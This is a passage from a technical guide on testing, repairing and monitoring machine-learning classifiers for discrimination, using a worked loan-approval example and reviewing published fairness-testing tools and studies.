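They also ask why discrimination is wrong. Rejecting applicants because they have attached earlobes is irrational, but rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because sex, unlike earlobe shape, affects where people live, what they study and how others treat them. Flipping the attribute would give the same test result in both cases. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that calling an action discriminatory means judging it as well as describing it, which requires a moral theory of what is fair.

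Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, review three earlier replies:

- Greiner and Rubin propose changing only the race that the decision-maker perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference. Mossé and colleagues object that perceptions of race are themselves bound up with perceptions of names and schools.
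- Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of features, any of which a researcher can change separately. Kohler-Hausmann answers that changing one may alter how the rest fit together.
- Weinberger treats names and similar features as signals of race, which can change while race stays the same. To meet the objection, everything associated with race would have to be only a signal, and that denies the view of race on which the objection rests.

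Mossé and colleagues build on the idea that race is a bundle of features such as ancestry, appearance and social position. In their model, race relates to these features as red relates to its shades. If a bird pecks at anything red, its pecking at a crimson object can be explained by the object's being red or by its being crimson, and neither explanation requires changing the colour while keeping the shade. Similarly, changing race means changing some of the features in the bundle, and race has a well-defined effect if different ways of making the change lead to roughly the same result.

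Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a job application suggests a different race, and so does replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. A tester can make each change on its own and compare the results. If the two changes affect a hiring classifier's output differently, the classifier has no single "effect of race", and the tester should report the two effects separately.

The model doesn't determine which features should change. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employer fired a gay man. The Supreme Court's majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change his sex, and choosing between them is partly a moral decision.

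The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that a program uses a field marked "sex", because a tester can change that field alone. The tester needs further argument to show that using the field wrongs anyone, or that ignoring it makes the program fair.

### What a flip test can establish

Running both a simple flip and an adjusted one gives the tester more to go on:

| Simple flip | Flip with related features adjusted | Likely explanation |
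|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | Decision changes | The classifier uses the attribute, and a realistic counterpart also gets a different decision |
| Decision changes | Decision stays the same | The classifier uses the attribute, but related features offset it, as with the cleaner |
| Decision stays the same | Decision changes | Other features carry the attribute's influence, as in the hiring program |
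| Decision stays the same | Decision stays the same | Neither comparison reveals a problem for this person |

Because a comparable wife gets the same result, the cleaner's case meets a requirement that comparable men and women get the same decision. It is still a bug if the requirement is that sex must play no part in the decision. Flip invariance as usually written covers every possible input, including female husbands and ten-year-old borrowers, so a team that cares only about possible people has to say so in the requirement.

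The loan classifier's 30 pairs are stronger evidence than most generated pairs because one member of each is a real application. They prove that the classifier uses group membership and that this affected its decisions on 30 actual applicants. Some of the other 970 may still have been refused because of a feature that stands in for their group, which flipping group membership alone would not reveal.

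## Running the tests and judging whether they are enough

The loan classifier's 14-point approval gap comes from testing one model, with one cut-off, on 1,000 complete applications. The same test can give a different result if the lender includes more or less of the lending process in the system under test.

### Where the system begins and ends

The narrowest system is the score alone. A calibration test, for example, gives the same result wherever the lender sets its cut-off. Approval rates do depend on the cut-off, and moving it can create or remove a gap. Suppose the 1,000 applicants' scores lead to these approvals:

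| Cut-off | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 420 of 600 (70%) | 272 of 400 (68%) | 2 | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 300 of 600 (50%) | 144 of 400 (36%) | 14 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 60 of 600 (10%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 5 | 0.50 |

With a tolerance of ten points, the same model fails at a cut-off of 0.60 and passes at the other two. At 0.80 the gap is small only because the lender refuses almost everyone. A team therefore needs to test at the cut-off it will use. New York City's audits of scoring tools use the median score instead, so they can miss a gap at the employer's cut-off.

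Testing the wider system also covers the steps that prepare data for the model. Suppose another 20 people in group A and 80 in group B leave the savings field blank. If the software enters zero and the model then refuses all 100, the approval rates fall to 48% and 30%, a gap of 18 points. If the software instead enters the average savings of people with similar incomes, the model might approve 10 of the 20 and 32 of the 80, and the gap would be 13 points. A tester who discarded incomplete applications would measure a gap of 14 points whichever method the software used.

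The widest system includes the loan officers who see the score. If they overturn 30 of the 300 refusals in group A and 52 of the 256 in group B, the final approval rates are 55% and 49%, and the lender passes. If they overturn 60 in group A and 12 in group B, the rates are 60% and 39%, and the gap grows to 21 points. The lender can calculate these gaps from its records. A flip test on officers is difficult, though, because an officer may recognize the second copy of an application.

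The requirement should determine which system to test. The lender's requirement limits the gap in approval rates, so if officers can overrule the model, the test should include their decisions. But the requirement covers only complete applications, so harm from blank fields would not violate it until its owner extends it to incomplete applications.

### The same model on different machines

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so a score depends slightly on the hardware and its precision settings. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) measured how much this affects fairness tests. In the study, a language model with four billion parameters made 204,204 decisions about people in public datasets. A common setting that speeds up the arithmetic changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and the people affected were only partly the same. None of the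 fairness verdicts in the study's main tests changed.

Larger cuts in numerical precision had larger effects. A 24-billion-parameter model predicted from 20,000 census records whether people had jobs. Using 32-bit numbers, it selected 44.7% of them and narrowly failed, with a gap between men and women of 5.7 points against the study's tolerance of five. An 8-bit version selected 54.4% and passed with a gap of 4.2 points. When the researchers moved its cut-off to select as many people as the 32-bit version, the gap was 5.4 points and it failed. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from selecting more people.

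The 32-bit result was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 7.0 points. In the study, changing the precision never affected whether a classifier passed the four-fifths rule. The risk is mainly to classifiers already close to a limit.

### Why retraining changes the gap

Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, but *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (Qian, Pham and colleagues, 2021) showed that the same code, data and seed often produce different models. Processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the totals slightly different. These differences can grow over a long training run.

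In one study, researchers trained image classifiers with 27 techniques, 16 times each, keeping everything fixed between runs, including the random seed. With one technique, the demographic parity gap still ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percentage points. Another technique scored 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another on a measure with a limit of 20%, so it passed once and failed once. A single run could also make a harmful repair look useful. One repair appeared to reduce a measure of bias from 7.8% to 6.1%, but the average over all 16 runs was 8.7% with the repair and 7.4% without it.

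Training those 432 models took 7,117 hours, or about 16 hours each. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) found that the order of the training data has an immediate effect on fairness. To measure the variation with less computation, they proposed tracking how the gap changes between successive passes through the data in a single training run.

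Newer results also show variation between runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six versions of a speech model that differ only in seed. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the spread between versions was 2.7 times as wide as the confidence interval from a single version. Zhang and Chu retrained a small network with a new seed, which changed 6 of its 60 fairness verdicts.

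Some procedures barely depend on the random seed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports that a method for correcting a finished model's predictions produced almost identical group rates across 20 seeds. This was partly because the group sizes in the data determined which group the method treated as disadvantaged.

The usual confidence interval accounts for variation between samples of applicants but not between training runs. That is enough if the lender deploys exactly the model it tested. If the lender retrains every month, it needs to test each new model, or test several and judge the training process as a whole. Suppose the approval gap varies between retrained models with a standard deviation of three points. Combined with the sampling error of 3.2 points, this gives a standard error of √(3.2² + 3²), or about 4.4 points. The 95% interval for the average gap then runs from about 5 to 23 points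 instead of 8 to 20.

### What to record

For someone else to be able to repeat a test, the team should keep:

- the model file and its checksum, a short code that changes if the file does;
- the test records, with the rules for group labels, missing values and any survey weights;
- the cut-off, and what happens to a score exactly on it;
- the hardware, software versions, numerical precision and batch settings;
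- the training data, code and seed, if the test covers retraining.

Instructions for retraining a classifier can't replace the saved model file. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes work in which fixing the seed and other random components reproduced the results on the same machine but not on a different one.

Zhang and Chu recommend running each test twice, in separate processes. Two runs may not be enough, since a third run of one of their configurations differed on four decisions after the first two had agreed. They also want the auditor to choose the configurations in advance, because a company could otherwise report whichever one passes. If an outside firm hosts the model, the tester often can't check the configuration and should record it as unverified.

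Running a model costs much less than retraining it. The four-billion-parameter model cost $42.49 per million decisions in strict 32-bit arithmetic and $5.63 in a 16-bit version. A search that tried 100,000 attribute flips would need 200,000 decisions and cost less than ten dollars.

### How much testing is enough

If the requirement limits a gap between groups, the confidence interval shows whether the sample is large enough. If the requirement is that changing the protected attribute must never change a decision, it's harder to know when to stop. A tester who tries n randomly chosen inputs and finds no discriminatory pair can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of all inputs are discriminatory. For 1,000 inputs, that is 0.3%, which could still be 30 million of the ten billion possible applications on a ten-field form.

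Random samples can miss real violations. Huang and colleagues drew 100 rounds of 100 inputs from a bank's marketing data and changed the person's age in each. This changed no decisions in four of the eight networks they tested, but a solver-guided search found a discriminatory pair in all four.

Software testers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Line coverage is of little use for a neural network, which runs much the same code for every input. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates.

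Applicants from group A alone could activate every neuron, giving full coverage, and the tester would still learn nothing about how the network treats group B. Full coverage may also be impossible because, as Biswas observes, networks trained on this kind of data can have many neurons that never activate. Huang and colleagues add that most coverage tools don't look for the points where a prediction changes, which makes the tools hard to adapt to discrimination testing.

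Testers can also cover combinations of feature values. Pairwise coverage requires every combination of values of any two features to appear in at least one test. With ten features of ten values each, this takes at least 100 tests, and a few hundred are enough. If each test includes an attribute flip, the set will expose any discrimination that always occurs when two features have particular values. It may miss discrimination that depends on three features, because a given combination of three values occurs in one in 1,000 possible applications, and 200 pairwise tests would have about a one-in-five chance of including it. Three-way coverage would guarantee that the combination is tested, but takes at least 1,000 tests.

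This guarantee doesn't help much with a model that adds up small effects from many features, because no short list of feature values determines who is near the cut-off.

Chen and colleagues wrote in their survey that they knew of no research on how to judge whether a set of fairness tests is adequate. To find out whether a coverage measure predicts how many fairness bugs a test set will find, researchers could take neural networks with known fairness violations, build test sets of equal size but different coverage, and count the violations each set exposes. Without evidence that coverage predicts this, high coverage is a weak reason to stop testing.

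A tester who can see the scores can prioritize better by first testing people who score near the cut-off. If flipping a person's group membership changes their score by some amount, it can change the decision only when the original score is within that amount of the cut-off. For example, if the flip never moves a loan score by more than 0.04 and the cut-off is 0.60, the tester can skip everyone who scores below 0.56 or above 0.64.

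Akash and colleagues rank failures by severity. Their tool, HyFair, runs the network on versions of a person that differ only in protected attributes and counts the distinct outcomes, treating scores within about 0.05 of each other as the same. In one network trained on the Adult dataset, searches found an average of 2,245 discriminatory inputs, of which only about four reached the maximum of 19 distinct outcomes.

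### Proving that no discriminatory pair exists

Exhaustive methods can prove that a network has no discriminatory pairs, but only if they finish. The table compares three of them.

| | Fairify | PyFair | HyFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks searched for pairs | 25 | 17 | 20 |
| Neurons per network | 10 to 318 | 10 to 221 | 10 to 318 |
| Time limit | 30 minutes per network | 30 minutes per proof | 100 seconds per solver run |
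| Networks with a pair found | 19 | 15 | 18 |
| Networks proved fair | None | 2 of 5 that were fair by design | 2 reported, both doubtful |

These networks are hard to verify because each neuron can be active or inactive, so 30 neurons allow more than a billion patterns. For each region of inputs, Fairify reduces this number by removing the neurons that can't become active there. For example, suppose a neuron is active only when 2a − 3b − 1 is positive. In a region where a is between 0 and 1 and b is between 1 and 2, the largest possible value is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so Fairify can remove the neuron for that region without changing any decision.

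If the solver still can't finish, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated runs and seem unlikely to matter. A proof obtained this way covers only the reduced network, so the developer would have to deploy that version.

A single region with a discriminatory pair shows that a network is unfair, but proving fairness requires the solver to rule out such pairs in every region. Fairify could not determine whether six of the 25 networks were fair. With twice the time and smaller regions, it found discriminatory pairs in three of those six. On the networks trained on the Adult data, it reached a result for fewer than 5% of the regions in the original 30 minutes.

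It did determine whether every region contained discriminatory pairs for three small networks. One of them, a credit classifier with 24 neurons, had such pairs in only two of its 201 regions. Huang and colleagues searched the same network from 1,500 starting inputs and found none, and PyFair didn't find any either. Exhaustive checking is most useful for rare faults like these.

PyFair follows the possible paths through two joined copies of a network. To test whether it could complete a proof, Huang and colleagues set every weight leading from the protected attribute to zero in five networks. Reading the weights was enough to show that the attribute had no effect. PyFair proved this for the networks with 23 and 24 neurons, in one case two seconds before the time limit, but ran out of time on those with 64, 114 and 138. For a model that doesn't use the protected attribute at all, it is therefore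 much easier to prove flip invariance by inspecting the model's inputs.

HyFair represents each neuron's state as 0 or 1 and looks for the input on which the two copies' scores differ most. It usually finds a first pair faster than Fairify, in one case taking half a second instead of 82. Akash and colleagues describe two networks as certified fair because HyFair found no pair in them, but in their own comparison Fairify found pairs in both.

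HyFair accepts score differences of up to 0.05, which can change a decision near the cut-off, and this may explain part of the conflict. But in one of the two networks, Fairify's examples typically produced about four distinct outcomes, which implies larger differences. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their certification depends on the time limit and the starting point, so these two results are better treated as inconclusive.

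All of these networks are small. Even the simple network that Zhang and Chu trained on tables of personal data has 384 hidden neurons, more than the largest one here, and language models have billions of parameters. Huang and colleagues also warn that the solver's description of a network may not match how a real computer rounds numbers. A team with a proof should still run flip tests on the deployed system, especially on applicants close to the cut-off.

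## Bug reports, repair and the decision to accept

A tester who finds a fairness bug usually needs an engineer to reproduce and repair it, and the owner of the requirement to judge how serious it is. An ordinary bug report gives the steps that trigger the fault, the expected result and the actual one. A fairness bug report needs more, because no single output shows the fault and a gap between groups may be partly due to chance.

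For the loan classifier, the report could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Approval rates in groups A and B differ by at most ten percentage points. Owner: the head of consumer lending |
| System under test | The model file and its checksum, with a cut-off of 0.60. Loan officers changed no decisions |
| Test data | 1,000 complete applications from one quarter, 600 from group A and 400 from group B |
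| Result | 300 approvals in group A (50%) and 144 in group B (36%): a gap of 14 points and a ratio of 0.72 |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for future applicants: 8 to 20 points |
| Other measures | Gaps of 8 points in true positive rates, 0 in false positive rates and 7 in precision |
| Attribute flips | 30 decisions change: 12 refusals in group B become approvals, and 18 approvals in group A become refusals |
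| Example | An applicant in income band 10 and savings band 9 scores 0.59 in group B and 0.63 in group A |
| Effect | At group A's approval rate, 56 more people in group B would have got a loan |
| Cause | Unknown |

Readers who prefer another measure can calculate it from the counts, and the engineer can run the example immediately. Since the applications contain personal data, the report should list where authorized staff can find them instead of attaching them.

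### Symptom, location and cause

The 14-point gap is a symptom, and the attribute flips show how much of it comes from direct use of the applicant's group. If the classifier treated everyone as a member of group A, it would approve 12 more people in group B, raising that group's approval rate to 39%. If it treated everyone as a member of group B, it would approve 18 fewer people in group A, lowering that group's rate to 47%. The gap would be 11 points in either case. Direct use of the group therefore accounts for only about three points, and the classifier would still fail if an engineer removed that use.

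A location is where the symptom appears, such as a range of inputs, a feature or a neuron. If all 30 changed decisions have scores between 0.56 and 0.64, the engineer knows which applications to examine but not why the model scores them as it does.

To find the cause, the engineer has to change one suspected cause at a time and see whether the gap shrinks:

| Possible cause | Example | Experiment |
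|---|---|---|
| Data | The training data contain few self-employed people from group B | Add more of them and retrain |
| Labels | Staff recorded a default after one missed payment in group B but after three in group A | Apply one rule to everyone and retrain |
| Code | The software miscalculates yearly income for people with weekly wages, most of whom are in group B | Correct the calculation and rerun the test |
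| Policy | The lender refuses anyone who has moved house in the past year | Rerun the test without the rule |

Several causes may contribute to one gap. The fault may also return if an engineer repairs only the location where it was found. For example, switching off a neuron that responds to group membership does not correct wrong labels in the training data, and the model will learn from them again when it is retrained.

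### Remi: rules that describe where a program discriminates

A list of discriminatory pairs doesn't tell an engineer what the pairs have in common. Remi, the tool in *Fairness Invariants*, summarizes them as rules:

1. For each record, Remi creates a counterpart by changing the protected attribute and any features that depend on it.
2. It runs the program on both and labels the pair fair if the decisions agree and unfair if they differ.
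3. It arranges the pairs as training data. The simplest arrangement keeps each original record with its pair's label. Others add the counterpart as a separate row, or add its changed values to the same row.
4. It trains a decision tree to predict the label from a series of conditions on the features.
5. It turns each path that leads mostly to unfair pairs into a rule.
6. It places the rules in front of the program as guardrails. If a new applicant matches a rule, the software withholds the automatic decision and refers the case to a person. A variant changes the decision instead.

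Some tree-building methods choose conditions by their effect on entropy, a measure of how mixed a set is. If a share p of the pairs is unfair, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the hiring program that discriminates through college rank, 2,250 of 30,000 pairs are unfair, so p is 7.5% and the entropy is 0.38 bits. A set that contains only fair or only unfair pairs has an entropy of zero. The tree splits the pairs on conditions that bring the entropy closer to zero.

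Remi found 97 rules for this program, which together cover 98% of the unfair pairs. The most productive rule covers 301 of these pairs. It describes majority applicants with about 12 to 15 years of experience and a college ranked about 15th to 17th. Their minority counterparts would have attended a college ranked about 18th to 23rd. The applicant described earlier, with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16th, matches this rule.

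The program needs so many rules because the tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed value. For most applicants from the majority, the pair is unfair when the college's rank exceeds their years of experience by less than five. These cases form a diagonal band on a graph of rank against experience, which the tree has to cover with small rectangles.

The guardrails cut the number of discriminatory cases from 2,250 to 2, but they also withheld decisions in 2,670 fair cases. About 4,900 of the 30,000 applicants, or 16%, would therefore need a human decision. That many false alarms is hard to reconcile with the tree's reported precision of 99%. The withheld decisions may still be unfair, because the people who review them may discriminate in the same way, and nobody has tested whether they do.

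The guardrails worked better on simpler programs. In one that predicts reoffending, a single rule (age 20 or under, with at most three previous offences) covered all 206 cases in which changing a person's sex changed the prediction, and the guardrail withheld no fair decisions. In a program that decides partly at random, however, 1,338 of 3,286 discriminatory cases remained, and the guardrails withheld 1,567 fair decisions.

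*Fairness Invariants* also tests Remi on 20 neural networks, using discriminatory inputs found by existing search tools. On 12 networks trained on the Adult data, the guardrails reduced the number of discriminatory inputs by 42% to 56% for inputs from Themis and by 87% to 95% for inputs from LIMI. In the first of these networks, the number fell from 7,173 to 4,111 for Themis and from 38,049 to 4,294 for LIMI. The remaining numbers are similar, so LIMI's higher percentage mostly reflects its larger starting number.

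The counts may be wrong. For comparison, the study retrained the networks on the discriminatory inputs, and five of the retrained networks then predicted a low income for almost everyone. Such a network would give both members of nearly every pair the same prediction, yet the study reports more than 11,000 discriminatory cases for each of the five. The count is 11,208 or 11,209 for four of them, and the cleaned Adult data contain 11,208 high earners, so the study may have counted wrong predictions instead of discriminatory pairs. The hiring program is better evidence for Remi, because readers can see in its code exactly where it discriminates.

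### FairLint-DL: a check inside the code editor

Most tools test a finished model, but *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) presents an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that developers can use before they train one. The developer right-clicks on a data file and selects the outcome and the protected attributes. The extension then trains a small neural network on the data and tests that network for discrimination. It reports gaps between groups, the most influential features and a fairness score from 0 to 100. Training takes about 77 seconds the first time, and the analysis takes another 12.

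FairLint-DL also tries to locate the discrimination within the network. It finds the layer most sensitive to discriminatory inputs, then forces each neuron in that layer on or off and measures how the result changes, a method it takes from DICE. On the Adult data, it identified the second layer and three of that layer's 32 neurons. However, those neurons belong to FairLint-DL's own network, so the developer can't use them to determine which neurons to change in the real model.

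FairLint-DL's main measure of discrimination is also misleading. For each person, it averages the network's predicted probability over all values of the protected attributes and calculates the entropy of that average. If the network gives an applicant a 50% chance of repaying regardless of their group, the entropy is still one bit, the maximum. FairLint-DL classes anyone above 0.1 bits as a victim of discrimination, which includes everyone with an average probability between about 1.3% and 98.7%.

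It also divides each person's lowest predicted probability by their highest, and this ratio does show whether the protected attributes matter:

| Share of people tested | Adult | German Credit | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 bits | 96.0% | 100.0% | 51.6% |
| Ratio below 0.80 | 69.8% | 3.5% | 42.2% |

On German Credit, FairLint-DL's entropy measure flagged everyone, although protected attributes made a large difference to only 3.5% of people. It did so because the network was uncertain about its predictions. The network's accuracy was 68.5%, below the 70% it would have reached by calling every loan good. A developer can use FairLint-DL as an early warning about a dataset, but should rely on the ratios and group gaps instead of the entropy, and still has to test the real model.

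### Repair before, during and after training

Engineers can repair a classifier by changing its training data, the way it learns or the decisions it produces.

Reweighing is a repair made before training that gives some training examples more influence than others. Each combination of group and outcome gets a weight equal to the share of examples it would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual share. In the loan data, 60% of applicants are in group A and 60% would repay, so if the two were unrelated, reliable applicants in group A would make up 36% of the data. They actually make up 40%, so each gets a weight of 0.9. Unreliable applicants in group A and reliable applicants in group B get 1.2, and unreliable applicants in group B get 0.8. With these weights, both groups have a repayment rate of 60%.

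In adversarial debiasing, a second model learns to predict each person's group from the classifier's output, and the training process penalizes the classifier when those predictions are accurate. After training, engineers can change decisions near the cut-off, for instance by approving borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group and refusing those from the other. These changes depend on group membership, and American law forbids adjusting the scores or cut-offs of employment tests on that basis.

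These repairs often have side effects. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied eight repair methods to four kinds of classifier. The next table shows average results for several methods on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute and predicted high income as the favourable outcome. Correlation tuning adjusts the training data to weaken the influence of the protected attribute. MAAT averages the predictions of two models, one trained for accuracy and one for fairness.

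| Repair | Accuracy | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Correlation tuning, before training | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing, during training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| Changing borderline decisions, after training | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 |
| MAAT, two models combined | 84.4% | 10.2 | 6.0 |

Adversarial debiasing nearly closed the gap in favourable predictions but more than doubled the gap in equal opportunity. A team that measured only favourable predictions would therefore choose it over correlation tuning, even though correlation tuning is the better choice for equal opportunity. Results also vary between datasets. With sex as the protected attribute in the COMPAS data, adversarial debiasing widened the gap in favourable predictions from 28 to 35 points.

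### Recent comparisons

The same study compared these methods with language models that make the predictions themselves. Li and colleagues converted each record into text and gave the model 16 examples with known outcomes, chosen in various ways to reduce bias. Across six tasks, the ordinary repair methods' average gap in favourable predictions was 48% smaller than the language model's, and their accuracy was 11% higher. Language models trained on the full dataset performed about as well as the ordinary methods, but this cost $8.32 and took 1.1 hours for each task and method. The language models all date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better.

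Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, partly because the studies used balanced test sets, with equal numbers from each combination of group and outcome. When Li and colleagues replaced the balanced test sets with random samples, the average gap in favourable predictions rose by 138%. On a balanced test set, for example, the loan classifier would approve 40% of group A (the average of 70% and 10%) and 36% of group B (the average of 62% and 10%). The gap would be four points instead of 14, because balancing removes the difference in repayment rates.

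Most repair tools return one repaired model, so the lender cannot choose how much accuracy to give up. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) offers several. Its tool trains random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A genetic algorithm varies the forest's settings and the share of training records in which the protected attribute is flipped. The tool returns a set of models in which none beats another on both accuracy and the gap in favourable predictions.

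With race as the protected attribute in the Adult data, these models had an average gap of 7.3 points and an accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 10.2 points and 84.1% for an ordinary random forest. In the COMPAS data, again with race as the protected attribute, the gap stayed at 15 points. d'Aloisio and colleagues also report lower recall (the share of each outcome's cases that a model identifies) than for ordinary classifiers, but this may not be a real side effect. In their results, every ordinary classifier's recall equals its accuracy to three decimal places, which happens when recall is an average weighted by how common each outcome is. FairRF's recall doesn't equal its accuracy, so the study seems to have calculated it differently.

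### One repair of the loan classifier

Suppose an engineer repairs the loan classifier and its decisions on group A stay the same. In group B it now approves 142 of the 200 people who would repay and 26 of the 200 who would not.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in group B | 36% | 42% |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Gap in approval rates | 14 points | 8 points |
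| Gap in true positive rates | 8 points | 1 point, in favour of group B |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0 points | 3 points |
| Gap in precision | 7 points | 9 points |
| Accuracy | 76.4% | 77.6% |

The classifier now meets the ten-point tolerance on these applications, and the gap in true positive rates has nearly closed. The gap in precision, however, has widened. Of the 24 additional people approved in group B, only 18 (75%) would repay, so the group's precision has fallen from 86% to 85%, compared with 93% in group A. The lender makes money on the new loans only if a default costs less than three times what the lender earns from a repaid loan.

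Fairea, a method that Hort, Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, provides a baseline for judging such trade-offs. It replaces a growing, randomly chosen share of the unrepaired classifier's decisions with one fixed decision. As that share grows, the gap between groups shrinks to zero, but accuracy falls. A worthwhile repair should be more accurate than this baseline at the same gap. Hort and colleagues tested 12 repair methods and found that 15% of the repairs fell below the baseline. Another 34% both reduced accuracy and increased bias.

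For the loan classifier, replacing 43% of decisions with approvals would reduce the approval gap to eight points and accuracy to 69.4%. The repaired classifier has the same gap and an accuracy of 77.6%, so it easily beats this baseline. The baseline doesn't work for every measure. If the lender approved everyone, precision would equal the repayment rate, which is 67% in group A and 50% in group B, so the precision gap would be 17 points instead of zero. A real lender also couldn't calculate accuracy for the people it refused.

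### Why repeated repair makes a classifier look fairer than it is

Engineers rarely succeed with their first repair, so they try several, run the same test after each one and keep the repair with the best result. That result may be due to chance.

Suppose an engineer tries 20 repairs, none of which changes the true gap of 14 points. If the measured gaps vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the smallest of the 20 will typically be about nine points. The engineer would report that the classifier now meets the ten-point tolerance, but the gap among next quarter's applicants would again be about 14 points.

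Engineers can also fit a repair to particular test cases. Retraining on the 30 discriminatory pairs may correct those 30 decisions but leave similar applicants exposed to discrimination. Similarly, a classifier repaired using one search tool's findings may still fail many of another tool's tests.

The usual remedy is to withhold some test data from the people making repairs and use it only for the final decision. Anyone describing a test should state whether this was done. d'Aloisio and colleagues mostly describe using one part of the data to guide the search and keeping another part unseen until the end. But in one passage they say that the search scores its candidates on the testing set, which would make the final results too favourable.

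Reserving data makes estimates less precise. If the lender split its 1,000 applications in half, the standard error of the approval gap would rise from 3.2 to about 4.5 percentage points. The measured gap would then have to be below about 2.5 points for a 90% interval to show that the true gap was within ten points.

New applications make a better test than reserved data if the team can wait. The lender can run the repaired classifier on next quarter's applications without using its decisions, and compare approval rates immediately. If a team has to use reserved data more than once, it can decide in advance how many times and apply the Bonferroni correction to the tests. The team should also keep the old failures as regression tests to check that later changes haven't brought those faults back, though passing them doesn't rule out other faults.

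### Who accepts the repair, and on what criteria

The engineer who made a repair should not also decide whether it is good enough. d'Aloisio and colleagues describe a division of work in which domain and legal experts define the requirement and engineers build a system to meet it. For the loan classifier, the head of consumer lending owns the requirement and would decide, advised by people who understand credit risk and discrimination law.

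The lender should write the criteria before anyone sees the results, or it may adjust them to fit the best repair so far. They could include:

- **Approval gap:** the whole 90% interval is within ten points, on applications that nobody used for the repair.
- **Side effects:** the precision gap is at most ten points, and neither group's approval rate falls by more than two.
- **Attribute flips:** no more than 1% of decisions change.
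- **Subgroups:** no group of at least 50 people has an approval rate more than 15 points below the overall rate.
- **Known faults:** each remaining fault has an owner and a date for review.

The limit on falling approval rates prevents the lender from closing the gap by refusing more people in group A. The lender chooses the numbers in these criteria and should record its reasons for them.

The repaired classifier doesn't yet meet the first criterion. For future applicants, the 90% interval for its approval gap runs from about 3 to 13 points. If the true gap is eight points, the lender would need about 15,800 applications for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within ten points. At 1,000 applications a quarter, that would take nearly four years. If the true gap is five points, about 2,500 applications would be enough. The lender may therefore do better to look for a stronger repair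 than to wait for more evidence about this one.

Rejecting the repair would not help group B if the lender kept using the old classifier. The evidence that the repair improves on the old classifier is stronger than the evidence that it meets the tolerance, because both versions were tested on the same applications. If the repair only turned refusals into approvals, the 95% interval for the increase in group B's approval rate is about four to eight percentage points. The lender could reasonably use the repaired version while developing a better one, as long as the engineers did not tune the repair on these applications.

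The interviews by de Souza Santos and colleagues suggest that teams rarely work this formally. The 22 practitioners worked on four projects: a sign language translator, predictive models for the energy industry, language models for education, and facial recognition. They described repeated rounds of testing and adjustment, often guided by feedback from users or the customer. The study mentions no written criteria for ending the rounds, so these teams could easily have mistaken a lucky result for a successful repair.

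Some of the practitioners' methods were resourceful, such as changing the clothes, positions and hands of people in images, and generating artificial examples of people missing from the data. But they also described pressure to deliver quickly, which one said had prevented the team from investigating some bias problems in depth. Others lacked clear measures or colleagues with the experience to recognize certain biases. Several had not tested how their models would respond to large changes in the data, such as different lighting.

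### When not to deploy

A team that can't test the fairness requirement at all should not deploy the classifier. For example, a lender that doesn't know its applicants' groups and has no reliable way to estimate them can't show that approval rates are similar across groups, so it should collect that data first.

Repair may also be the wrong response when the recorded outcome isn't what the organization wants to predict. A city that uses arrest records to measure crime, for example, needs to predict a different outcome or make the decision another way.

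Guardrails can make a classifier impractical too. If a lender received 1,000 applications a quarter and had to refer 16% of them to staff, the rate in the hiring example, staff would have to review about 160 a quarter. Without enough reviewers, applicants who match a rule would wait longer than everyone else, and the delay could itself be an unequal outcome.

The alternative to a classifier is usually a human decision, which may be no fairer. Before withdrawing the loan classifier, the lender should compare the classifier's eight-point gap in approval rates between groups with the loan officers' gap, on similar applications and by the same criteria. If the officers' gap is 20 points, returning to them would make matters worse for group B. If it is five points, the lender has little reason to use the classifier unless it is much better at predicting who will repay.

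## Monitoring fairness after deployment

Suppose the lender starts using the repaired loan classifier, which approved 50% of group A and 42% of group B when the team tested it. In the next quarter, 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply. Group A's approval rate stays the same, but group B's falls to 36%, so the gap grows from 8 points to 14. A runtime monitor, which checks live decisions against the requirement, should warn the lender, preferably before the quarter ends. The EU AI Act's post-market monitoring duties will require many lenders to have some such system.

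A tester can choose inputs, for instance by drawing equal numbers from each group, but a monitor has only the applications people submit, which for group B is about six per working day. True outcomes arrive late, since a borrower may take years to repay, and are never observed for refused applicants. The applicant population also changes. If this spring's applicants have lower incomes than last autumn's, pooling the two gives a more precise estimate, but not of the current rate.

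The lender can still test attribute flips on live applications if it can run the model twice. Requirements about groups are harder to monitor because chance affects the rates and the data arrive slowly.

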